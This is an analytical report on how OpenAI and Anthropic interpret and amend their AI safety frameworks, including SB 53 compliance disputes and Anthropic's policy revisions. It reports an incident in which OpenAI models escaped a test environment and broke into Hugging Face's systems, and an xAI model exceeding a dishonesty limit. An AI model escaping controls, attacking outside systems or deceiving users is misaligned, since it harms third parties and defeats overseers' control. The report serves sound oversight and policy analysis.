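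OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months and thought the results suggested a low tendency toward misalignment. The monitoring offered some protection, but it didn't happen in real time, so it couldn't prevent harm. The disputed reading made a practical difference because, as OpenAI acknowledged, this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document in which the company argues that its safeguards are sufficient.

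### The Midas Project's complaint

Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments and therefore California law. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports the group's two main arguments. The first is that OpenAI couldn't show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The second is that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

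OpenAI replied that the group had misinterpreted the framework and said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53." A spokesperson said that substitute tests had shown no long-range autonomy and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who had read the relevant documents, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". In a later article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher adds that the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. Gallagher also points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model ships.

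Some disputes that seem to be about wording are about facts. Gallagher describes one from the same month, when Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode. The mode scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 percent for the Gemini 3 Pro model. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance", but a spokesperson said the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google also said it had done additional safety evaluations. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made the Midas Project suspect that Deep Think had been running on a new model. Outsiders couldn't tell from the framework which model was running.

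### What California's law requires

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026, a month before the release. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

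The difference between clarifying a commitment and changing it therefore matters legally. OpenAI had to publish a new version of the framework within 30 days if its note changed the requirement, but not if the note only explained what the framework had always meant.

The law also forbids materially misleading statements about whether a developer complies with its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. If OpenAI honestly but wrongly believed that it had complied, this exception could protect what it said about the release, but it wouldn't excuse the failure to comply.

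The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Gallagher doubts that the $1 million maximum deters a company valued at $730 billion.

The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. As of early December 2026, California doesn't appear to have announced any finding or penalty, so the meaning of the disputed passage remains legally untested.

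A similar dispute might not raise a legal question today. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal obligations. This is now the company's official framework under the California law, and it does not tie misalignment safeguards to the tier that corresponds to High. The Preparedness Framework remains in place and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic had also published a separate and, in Gallagher's view, much thinner document for legal purposes. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still applies to whatever else a developer publishes.

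### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that during an internal cybersecurity test, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased prototype had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This time the dispute was over whether a model had reached Critical, the higher of OpenAI's two levels.

A model can meet the definition of Critical in cybersecurity in either of two ways:

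- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking well-defended targets "given only a high level desired goal".

*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several critics who thought the models had crossed this line. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, argued that the models had operated independently over a weekend, tried different approaches and combined several unknown flaws, so they were Critical on "a plain reading". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold worked.

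Johnston also saw how OpenAI might disagree. The flaws in this incident may not have covered "all severity levels", which might require, for example, gaining complete control of a computer's operating system. But that phrase appears only in the first part of the definition. To reject the second part as well, OpenAI would have to argue that the strategy wasn't new, that the targets weren't well defended or that the models had more guidance than a general goal. OpenAI had made some of this difficult to argue by describing the incident as evidence that advanced models can find and exploit "novel attack paths in real-world systems".

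OpenAI could have made better arguments. Several models took part in the break-in, while the definition concerns what a single model can do. One successful break-in also doesn't show that a model could do the same to many critical systems. These points might justify leaving GPT-5.6 Sol at High, but they are less convincing for the stronger prototype.

OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's specific questions about whether the models were Critical. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a thorough review with outside advisers. A week after the disclosure, it added that the prototype was never meant for release and that it had deactivated the model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. It also said it would take the matter to the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee under the Preparedness Framework after the review.

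### How OpenAI classified Astra

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the incident. It had reached this conclusion only the night before. In the same announcement, it repeated that GPT-5.6 Sol was High but didn't give a level for the prototype.

OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development when a model reaches the Critical level, until it has specified a standard for the model's safeguards. The framework leaves unclear whether the halt applies to that model, its successors or all comparable work. Read literally, the rule would let OpenAI resume as soon as it had written the standard, although another passage requires sufficient safeguards to be in place during development.

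OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. On August 18, it said it had also stopped reinforcement learning, a type of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run remained on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, including some on Astra. The company was still putting the new requirements into practice and reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone added about 20 percent to the computation needed to run the models it covered.

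OpenAI had a reasonable case for not stopping all work on Astra on August 7, though a strict reader could object that it should have. At that point, OpenAI had found only that Critical capability was possible. For models that it forecasts will reach Critical, the framework requires additional safeguards but not a complete halt. OpenAI also needed to run Astra to test its safeguards.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) designated Astra as Critical. Astra had scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on the new test than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also had Astra attack a well-defended browser and operating system, and it found and exploited unknown flaws in both.

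By then OpenAI considered Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, and it had restarted the large training run four days earlier. The formal designation therefore didn't stop anything, apart from some smaller experimental runs that were still on hold. The disruptive decision came in August, when OpenAI acted on a doubt before its safeguards were ready.

### Timing

Nobody can see whether a developer is sincere about what it meant, but outsiders can check four things:

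- whether the developer published its reading before it knew the result
- whether the reading fits the text and its stated purpose
- whether the developer gains from the reading
- whether the developer also applies the reading when it leads to stricter treatment

OpenAI published its interpretation for GPT-5.3-Codex too late, in the same document that announced the model's designation as High. It had warning that the question would come up, since its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* system card had predicted in November 2025 that models would reach High in cybersecurity "in the near future". OpenAI could have published a one-sentence clarification then, when it would have been much more convincing.

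In April 2025, long before there was a result to argue about, an outside reader interpreted the passage in the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The post lists misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment among the consequences of High capability in cybersecurity, but qualifies this with "probably". This supports the Midas Project's reading, since the post's author had no launch to defend or attack. But the "probably" suggests that OpenAI didn't invent the ambiguity in February.

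An interpretation made after the result is known can still be honest. In Hart's example, the people who banned vehicles from the park may not have thought about roller skates until someone arrived wearing them. OpenAI itself also drew attention to the problem, in a document it knew critics would read. A company trying to hide a broken promise might have said nothing and hoped nobody compared the two documents.

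OpenAI had not publicly explained terms such as "all severity levels" before the Hugging Face incident, and it didn't explain them when Fortune asked. It therefore did not adopt a convenient interpretation, but critics had no reasoning to examine. When OpenAI later classified Astra, it used its published April 2025 definition word for word.

### Text and purpose

The framework's wording supports the Midas Project's reading. Where OpenAI wanted to limit a safeguard, it wrote the limit next to the safeguard, as with "for external deployment" and "for large-scale internal deployment". It could have added "if the model has long-range autonomy" in the same place. The framework also has a separate entry for long-range autonomy, in which OpenAI suggests a report on misalignment safeguards for a model that is High or Critical in any area. If that entry applies only to autonomous models, as its position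 implies, then on OpenAI's reading the cybersecurity requirement would largely repeat the entry.

OpenAI's case is stronger if we consider the purpose of the requirement. The framework describes a model that breaks out of its controls and acts alone for a long time, and a model that can't act alone for long is much less likely to do this. Fuller would have asked why the requirement existed before deciding what it covered, and here the framework gives the reason in the next column.

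But the purpose may also be a reason to apply the safeguards more broadly. A requirement that depends on autonomy is only useful if someone can tell when a model has it, and OpenAI had no robust test of autonomy, though it could test cybersecurity skills reasonably well. When a developer can measure only one half of a danger, it makes sense to act on that half, even if this sometimes means applying safeguards to a harmless model.

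The two sides were closer in practice than their statements suggest. The framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments a developer can use to show that it is safe from a misaligned model, so even if the safeguards were required, OpenAI might have complied by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't act autonomously. It would have had to make that argument in a Safeguards Report, describe the limitations of its evidence and persuade the Safety Advisory Group that the remaining risk was small enough. On OpenAI's reading, it could release the model without making that case.

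OpenAI could have found the problem earlier by checking its framework line by line, with a method like the one in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee...* (2025), which compares what a safety framework permits with what it claims. Instead, when the company introduced the framework in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it promised "two clear thresholds that map to specific operational commitments". That promise put it in a weak position to rely on any ambiguity in the commitments.

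The text supported OpenAI's decision on Astra fairly well, although a strict reader could have demanded more evidence. The definition refers to "many" critical systems, and the expert tests that OpenAI described involved one browser and one operating system. A company looking for an excuse could have insisted on a dozen systems. OpenAI evidently treated the tests as good evidence of a broader ability, which fits the purpose of an early safeguard.

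### Who gains

OpenAI clearly gained from its reading of the GPT-5.3-Codex requirement, since its monitoring wasn't good enough for a Safeguards Report. The opposite reading might have forced it to limit its own staff's use of the model or to improve the monitoring first. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, described similar pressure there. According to Gallagher, he thought the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", but he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions because of it.

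One reading of a commitment that favors the developer is weak evidence of dishonesty, because honest readings sometimes favor the developer too. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a developer interprets its commitments honestly, and that honest readings favor the developer half the time while dishonest ones always do. After one favorable reading, the chance that the developer is honest falls to 54 percent (0.35 out of 0.65). After three in a row, it is 23 percent. In this example, a single reading that goes against the developer would prove its honesty, though a real company could make a minor concession to look honest.

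Outsiders also see a biased sample of how developers interpret their commitments. If a developer quietly applies a stricter interpretation and delays a model, nobody complains and the decision may never become public. A developer that wants credit for such decisions has to publish them.

The published reading of Astra went against the developer's interests. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release and planned to limit access to its most advanced cybersecurity features. By contrast, OpenAI had a lot to lose by calling GPT-5.6 Sol Critical, because that model was already on the market. It had less to lose with the prototype, which it had shut down. Admitting that the prototype was Critical would mainly have been embarrassing and might have raised questions about similar models still in development. In September OpenAI called Astra the first model it had designated as Critical,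 so it evidently never gave the prototype that label.

### Applying the reading in the stricter direction

If OpenAI sincerely believed in February that the safeguards depend on long-range autonomy, it should have applied them once a High model showed that ability. The Hugging Face incident looked like such a case, because GPT-5.6 Sol was a High model and the models had reportedly worked independently for days. Johnston told Fortune that the models clearly had long-range autonomy, "so where are the safeguards now".

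OpenAI could answer that an evaluation is not a "large-scale internal deployment", the only situation in which the framework requires these safeguards. It had also switched off its deployment safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. This answer may fit the framework's wording, but it fits the purpose poorly, because the framework was meant to address models that get around a test environment's controls. OpenAI used that purpose to narrow the requirement in February, so it would have trouble ignoring it in July.

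After the incident, OpenAI did become stricter and began to require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework. These changes addressed much of the danger the critics had raised, though OpenAI didn't present them as a consequence of its February reading.

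The company also applied inconsistent standards of proof. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that level of capability, but it treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of that ability. The tests for autonomy were equally weak, so the same caution would have meant assuming that the model might have it. OpenAI could reply that it never promised such caution about autonomy in the framework. But the uncertainty would then have favored the company on the question that decided whether it needed the safeguards.

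In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation. Darren Kimura, who heads a company that sells AI control systems, thought such rules might be necessary but could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that can't afford them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A stricter reading of a commitment can therefore be in a developer's interest too, especially one that has already paid for the safeguards when its rivals haven't.

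## Changing a threshold or commitment before a release

When OpenAI's framework caused trouble in February 2026, the company kept the wording and argued about what it meant. A developer can also amend the wording, which can free it from a commitment that reinterpretation would not have removed. Anthropic has amended its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) eight times since September 2023 and keeps a log of the changes. Some of the changes fixed real problems, but one loosened a security requirement eight days before the first release subject to it.

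### Promises that stop being worth keeping

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) why someone who makes a sensible promise may later have good reason to break it. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want anyone to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never protect the area with dams. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But once enough houses are there, dams are worth their cost, and the government will build them. People expect this, so they build on the flood plain.

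Economists use the term "time inconsistency" for cases where a government's plan was best when the government made it but is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. This can happen even if the government's aims stay the same and it learns nothing new.

Suppose the imaginary developer promises to hold back any model that scores 160 until its safeguards are ready. If regulators and customers believe the promise, their trust is worth 20 to the developer. The next model has a 30 percent chance of reaching 160 before the safeguards are ready, and the developer would then lose 50 from the delay. The expected loss is 15, so the promise is worth making. Then the model scores 165 and the safeguards aren't finished. The developer would now lose 50 by keeping the promise but perhaps only 10, through criticism, by raising the cut-off, so it raises the cut-off. Anyone who knew these figures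 could have predicted that and would never have trusted the promise, so the developer would have been better off with a promise it couldn't break.

If its own staff also expect the cut-off to move, they have less reason to finish the safeguards on time, which makes the delay longer and the amendment more tempting.

Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when a government departs from them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested, for instance, that new rules for economic policy might take effect only after two years. Two years is far too long for AI, but Anthropic has no minimum delay. Until February 2026 it had to publish a new version of the RSP before the changes took effect, and since then it may publish on the day they take effect.

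The theory doesn't imply that every amendment is a broken promise, since a developer may have learned that its threshold measured the wrong thing. But it often learns this when a model is about to cross the threshold, which is also when it most wants to change the threshold.

### Which employees ASL-3 has to stop

Version 2.2 of the RSP took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. The amendment changed a footnote about insiders, meaning employees who might steal the model's weights. The table compares Anthropic's March text with version 2.2.

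| | Version 2.1 (March 31, 2025) | Version 2.2 (May 14, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the controls must reduce | "Most insider risk" | "Basic insider risk" |
| Insiders the standard excludes | Highly sophisticated ones working for a state | All sophisticated ones, and all who work for a state |
| Meaning of "sophisticated" | Not defined | Has standing access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access |

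The new definition of "sophisticated" matters most. Anthropic defined the word by access, although it usually suggests rare skill. The standard no longer covered an engineer of ordinary ability who could request an afternoon on those systems, even one acting out of greed or a grudge rather than for a foreign government. People with that access are also the best placed to steal the weights.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. For weapons, it was worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and it thought a jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause that. It also thought so few employees could steal the weights that they didn't affect the risk much. For automated research, it was worried about AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require theft.

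The argument about weapons is only partly convincing. An employee who sold the weights to one group would arm only that group, but an employee who put them online would permanently give everyone a model without safeguards. Such a leak is less likely when few people could steal the weights, but it would be just as harmful.

Holden Karnofsky, who was working on the policy at Anthropic by then, later recalled that people had disagreed about what ASL-3 security was for, and that some believed it should stop even technical employees with authorized access to the weights. Karnofsky thought this was unrealistic in the time the company had. If he was right, the amendment, which Anthropic described on its website as "a minor revision", seems to have brought the requirement closer to what the company could finish before the launch. Anthropic may have met the old standard anyway, but it published nothing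 that would let outsiders check.

### The promise to define ASL-4

In its first policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It then would not have had to decide whether a model needed protections that nobody had worked out yet.

Anthropic withdrew the promise in version 2.1, seven weeks before it released Opus 4. It explained in the changelog that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so tying each level to the next added needless complexity. Anthropic promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

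On the day of the launch, Obsolete published *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, which accused the company of abandoning one of its earliest promises. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed the definition of an ASL. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did specify capability thresholds for ASL-4, and its staff made the same argument online.

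The reply is about half right. In October 2024, Anthropic was still working on the thresholds that would require ASL-4. By May 2025 it had two: substantially helping a state's weapons program, and dramatically accelerating AI progress. It had added the first in the same version that withdrew the promise. But as Obsolete points out, the company had also promised to define "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model approaching ASL-4, before it trained an ASL-3 model. Anthropic did test Opus 4 for these capabilities, but the policy didn't specify the tests, and some had no clear cut-off.

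The timing also counts against Anthropic. It had warned in February that its next model might well need ASL-3, so by the end of March it knew that it could soon have to keep the promise.

Anthropic disclosed the withdrawal of its earlier commitment only in the changelog and a marked-up copy of the policy. The summary on its website mentioned the new commitment to reconsider thresholds but not the old one it replaced. The spokesperson rejected the suggestion that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, because the board has to approve amendments. This requirement slows the company down, but it doesn't stop an amendment that both the executives and the board want.

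### What happens if a rival is less careful

A developer can also write an exception into its commitment from the start. Anthropic and OpenAI have both included one for when a competitor releases something dangerous.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, reports that Anthropic's first exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, Anthropic broadened the exception to cover any other developer that passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, if this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, but it would have to acknowledge how high the overall risk was and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

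OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

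An exception like this makes a promise more believable, because outsiders know beforehand when it might lapse. OpenAI's is better drafted because it sets a minimum, though a careless enough competitor could make that minimum very low. The condition about overall risk also wouldn't stop ten developers from each adding a little risk.

Anthropic rewrote its policy before ever using the policy's exception. Karnofsky doubted that using the exception would have alarmed anyone, and he worried that other companies would learn they could drop a safety commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

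### The rewrite of February 2026

Until 2026, Anthropic based its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on if-then commitments, including a promise to stop if the required safeguards weren't ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on February 24, 2026, and removed much of this.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards aren't ready | Find equivalent interim measures, or withdraw the model and pause training of comparable ones | No general duty to pause |
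| Model helps novices make known biological or chemical weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better |
| Model can do an entry-level researcher's job | ASL-3 security and a case that the risk from misaligned goals is acceptable | No longer a threshold |
| AI dramatically accelerates AI progress | Security against theft by states, at a minimum | Security research and monitoring; security against states is a recommendation for the industry |
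| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Not covered |

Anthropic gave up promises about safeguards it would need later and replaced them mainly with disclosure. It did not lower the safeguards it already had. It may change the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, but will "strive to avoid" making them easier just because it is failing to meet them.

Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must estimate the overall risk from its models and explain whether the benefits justify it. The company has to admit when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If it relies heavily on the comparison with competitors to justify going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report. Under this policy, Anthropic could conclude that a model was dangerous and release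 it anyway, as long as it said so and gave its reasons.

Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment in two situations. The first is when it has, or will very soon have, a model that could dramatically accelerate research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong argument that they have contained the risk of catastrophe. In that case, Anthropic would match or exceed their precautions. It also promises to make a significant effort to adopt any better safeguard that a competitor has shown to be affordable, but not necessarily to delay for it.

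Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if its competitors were careless. Now it starts from weaker ones and raises them if its competitors are careful or far behind. The change matters most when nobody knows what the competitors are doing, which is most of the time, because Anthropic then doesn't have to add the strong safeguards that it would previously have kept.

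### Why Anthropic gave up the pause

Anthropic's official argument is that developers face a collective action problem, because the danger to the world depends on what all of them do. If one pauses and the others don't, Anthropic argues, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. It wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

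Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 10 percent if the careful developer keeps going, 12 percent if it pauses alone, and 2 percent if everyone pauses. Pausing alone then raises the risk, and a promise to pause only if others do looks better. But a pause might persuade governments or competitors to act. If *q* is the chance that a pause leads everyone else to pause too, the risk after a pause is 12 − 10*q* percent, which is below 10 percent only if *q* is more than 0.2.

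Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thought a pause was unlikely to persuade others. He expected some competitors to use it to catch up, and thought politicians would probably dismiss it as alarmism. Poor evidence was part of the reason. Even after supporting a long laboratory trial, Anthropic could not show whether the biological risk was low or high, a problem it calls a "zone of ambiguity". A company in this position might have to pause under its own rules long before it could convince anyone else of the danger.

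The collective-action argument also depends on Anthropic being more careful than whichever developer would overtake it. That may be true, but every developer can believe this about itself, and none will pause if they all do.

Karnofsky's other reasons had more to do with how the policy worked inside the company. He thought ASL-3 had succeeded because it was difficult but achievable. It gave many teams a common goal, and Anthropic built better defenses against jailbreaks than it otherwise would have. The later levels seemed to require protection against states, which he saw no way to achieve in time without slowing development drastically, perhaps for years. He thought goals like that didn't motivate anyone and added to the pressure to declare models below the thresholds. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by defining ASL-4 to be easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat the purpose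 of the policy.

He was also skeptical of binding commitments in general. A commitment stops the company from doing the wrong thing later if the people who write it predict the future correctly. If they don't, it can take up the safety staff's time or lead people to satisfy the wording while ignoring its purpose. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself to pause. But he didn't expect any leading company to slow down much because of a voluntary policy, and he preferred to admit this.

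This is close to what Kydland and Prescott would have predicted. If everyone expects a company to abandon a promise when it falls due, the promise has little value, and withdrawing it early is at least honest. But Anthropic made its promises easier to keep instead of making them harder to break, which is what Kydland and Prescott concluded people should do.

### GovAI's qualified approval

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use its exception for careless competitors, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer something else. They preferred the third option, and especially welcomed the Risk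 Reports because these also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

They still thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, and they didn't expect a report that admits a high risk to have the same effect. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the extra disclosure. They argued that if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should push harder for regulation.

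Their list of options leaves out some intermediate ones. They themselves suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required board approval for any release above a certain level of capability. It could also have promised a limited pause of, say, six weeks, which would cost much less than an open-ended one, so it would be easier to believe.

Anthropic later did something similar without having promised it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company stopped the general release of new advanced models in November so that its safety and security measures could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. The pause and the delay support Karnofsky's view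 that a company can act cautiously without a rule that forces it to. They also suggest that a short pause by one company was feasible after all. But Anthropic did not change the RSP and still listed the July version as current on December 2, so outsiders have no rule to appeal to if the pause ends too early.

### Two thresholds revised in mid-2026

Anthropic has kept adjusting the thresholds that remained after the rewrite. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes two such changes, one from May and one from July.

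The May revision changed the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. In February, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" attackers, such as a team with expert support and moderate resources, to make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Since May, the model has to be able to replace scarce human expertise. This means a well-funded team could use it to design and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, though the damage only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19.

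The threshold therefore became stricter in one respect and looser in another. Suppose a model can't replace the specialist but lets a team that already has one work three times as fast. It might well have crossed the February threshold, but it wouldn't cross the May one. A model that can replace the specialist for a weapon about as damaging as COVID-19 crosses only the new threshold. Anthropic made the change two weeks before it launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It said the purpose was to "better track the threat model of concern", but it didn't explain in the changelog what had been wrong with the old wording.

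The July revision changed the threshold for automated research. An earlier version, from 2025, was only about speed. Anthropic estimated that training had become about 35 times as effective each year between 2018 and 2024, so two years' progress in one year would be roughly a 1,000-fold increase (35 × 35). The July version also includes conditions about automation and further acceleration.

Anthropic gave a fuller explanation this time. People had asked what would happen if AI did much of the research but overall progress stayed the same. For example, progress without AI might slow from 10 points a year to 5, while AI doubles it back to 10. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't meet the threshold, which was meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration, because the trend might just continue. That is a sensible reading of the threshold's purpose, but some of the safeguards recommended at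 this threshold protect against theft, and a model that doubles the speed of research would be just as valuable to a thief whether or not overall progress sped up.

The revision took effect on July 8, one week before the evidence cutoff for the August Risk Report, in which Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. In November, Anthropic conceded that it had met the threshold under the new wording, so the revision did little to help it avoid that conclusion. The timing would look bad if Anthropic had continued to deny meeting the threshold.

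### Serious but not literal

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and concluded that he still takes safety frameworks "seriously" but no longer "literally". If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find some way to ignore it. If a model stays below the threshold but is obviously dangerous in the way the threshold was meant to detect, he expects the company to act as if it had crossed.

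The record mostly fits this description. xAI released a coding model that exceeded the company's limit on dishonesty, apparently because it thought the model was too weak for this to matter. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4, and OpenAI restricted its work on Astra. Both companies acted without proof that a threshold had been crossed, though their written rules partly account for that. Anthropic's pause in November went beyond anything in its policy.

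Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good decisions so far about what to release and when. He would still like them to honor a threshold when they are convinced that a particular case shouldn't count. People in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why the threshold doesn't apply, and some of those reasons will seem convincing at the time, so a commitment constrains a company only if the company keeps it even when it no longer agrees with it.

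He also accepts the main argument on the other side, that nobody will write a strict rule if it can never be relaxed. In the earlier example, a promise was worth 20 in trust and each delay meant a loss of 50. Suppose a stricter cut-off would catch half of the developer's models. If the developer can never waive the delay, its expected loss is 25 per model, which is more than the 20 it gains in trust, so it won't adopt the rule. If three in five of those models turn out to be harmless and the developer may waive the delay for them, the expected loss falls to 10 and the rule is worth adopting. If it may waive the delay whenever it likes, both the expected loss and the trust fall almost to zero.

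Anthropic's experience gives some support to this argument. Karnofsky wrote that he would have pushed for a much less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had known how hard it would be to revise. After seeing how people reacted to loosening it, he helped write a new version with fewer firm commitments. He was defending his own decision, so this isn't independent evidence. But a company that is free to relax its rules won't necessarily set strict ones. xAI could change its limits whenever it wanted, and they still allowed a model to lie almost half the time.

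Mowshowitz concludes that companies should be able to loosen their rules, but that the bar for doing so should be much higher than it is now, especially when something is about to trigger the rule. He also thinks companies should accept some real disadvantages from following rules they have come to think are mistaken. This seems right, because outsiders have no reason to rely on a rule that a company follows only when it agrees with it.

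### Telling a correction from an escape

A change to a rule is a correction if it makes the rule serve its purpose better, and an escape if it spares the company a burden the rule was meant to impose. Outsiders trying to judge which it is can look at when the company made the change, whether a release was pending, whether the rule became stricter or looser, and what reason the company gave.

| Change to the RSP | What was pending | Direction | Stated reason |
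|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-4 promise withdrawn, March 2025 | Opus 4, seven weeks later | Looser, though with a new threshold | Thresholds don't fall into neat levels |
| Insiders excluded, May 2025 | Opus 4, eight days later | Looser | Theft by insiders adds little risk |
| Version 3.0, February 2026 | No particular release | Looser on safeguards, stricter on disclosure | One company can't solve the problem alone |
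| Novel weapons, May 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two weeks later | Mixed | Better match to the threat |
| Automated research, July 2026 | Cutoff date for the Risk Report, one week later | Mixed | Detect acceleration, not just heavy use of AI |

The change about insiders looks most like a way to avoid a commitment. Anthropic loosened the rule just before it would have had to comply, and it doesn't seem to have learned anything new. When it revised the policy only six weeks earlier, it left that footnote broad. The facts it cited in May, that few employees could steal the weights and that jailbreaks were a bigger danger, must have been true in March too.

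Version 3.0 is harder to classify. It loosened far more than the insider amendment did, but Karnofsky had been pushing for it for a year, and he argued for making the change early because waiting until the last moment would look much worse. No release depended on it. However, two weeks earlier Anthropic had written that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models could do an entry-level researcher's job, and version 3.0 removed that threshold. Anthropic gained little from the removal in the short term, because it was already voluntarily publishing the kind of safety case that the threshold would have required. The removal mainly let it avoid the next step, security against theft by states.

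The reason a company gives is the easiest of these signs to fake, but outsiders can learn more from it by asking what the company knew when it last revised the rule. Loosening a rule because a new experiment contradicted it is different from loosening it because of an argument that was available all along. The changelog entry for the novel-weapons threshold gives too little detail to tell which happened.

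A developer could make the distinction much clearer by applying a looser rule only to later models. Anthropic could have adopted its new footnote on May 14 and still held Opus 4 to the old one, either by showing that its controls met the March standard or by waiting until they did. If the old rule was mistaken, this would have delayed one model unnecessarily. Mowshowitz wants companies to accept that kind of delay, and a company that did could much more easily convince people that it had changed the rule for the right reason.

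## Limiting discretion with presumptions, recorded overrides and outside review

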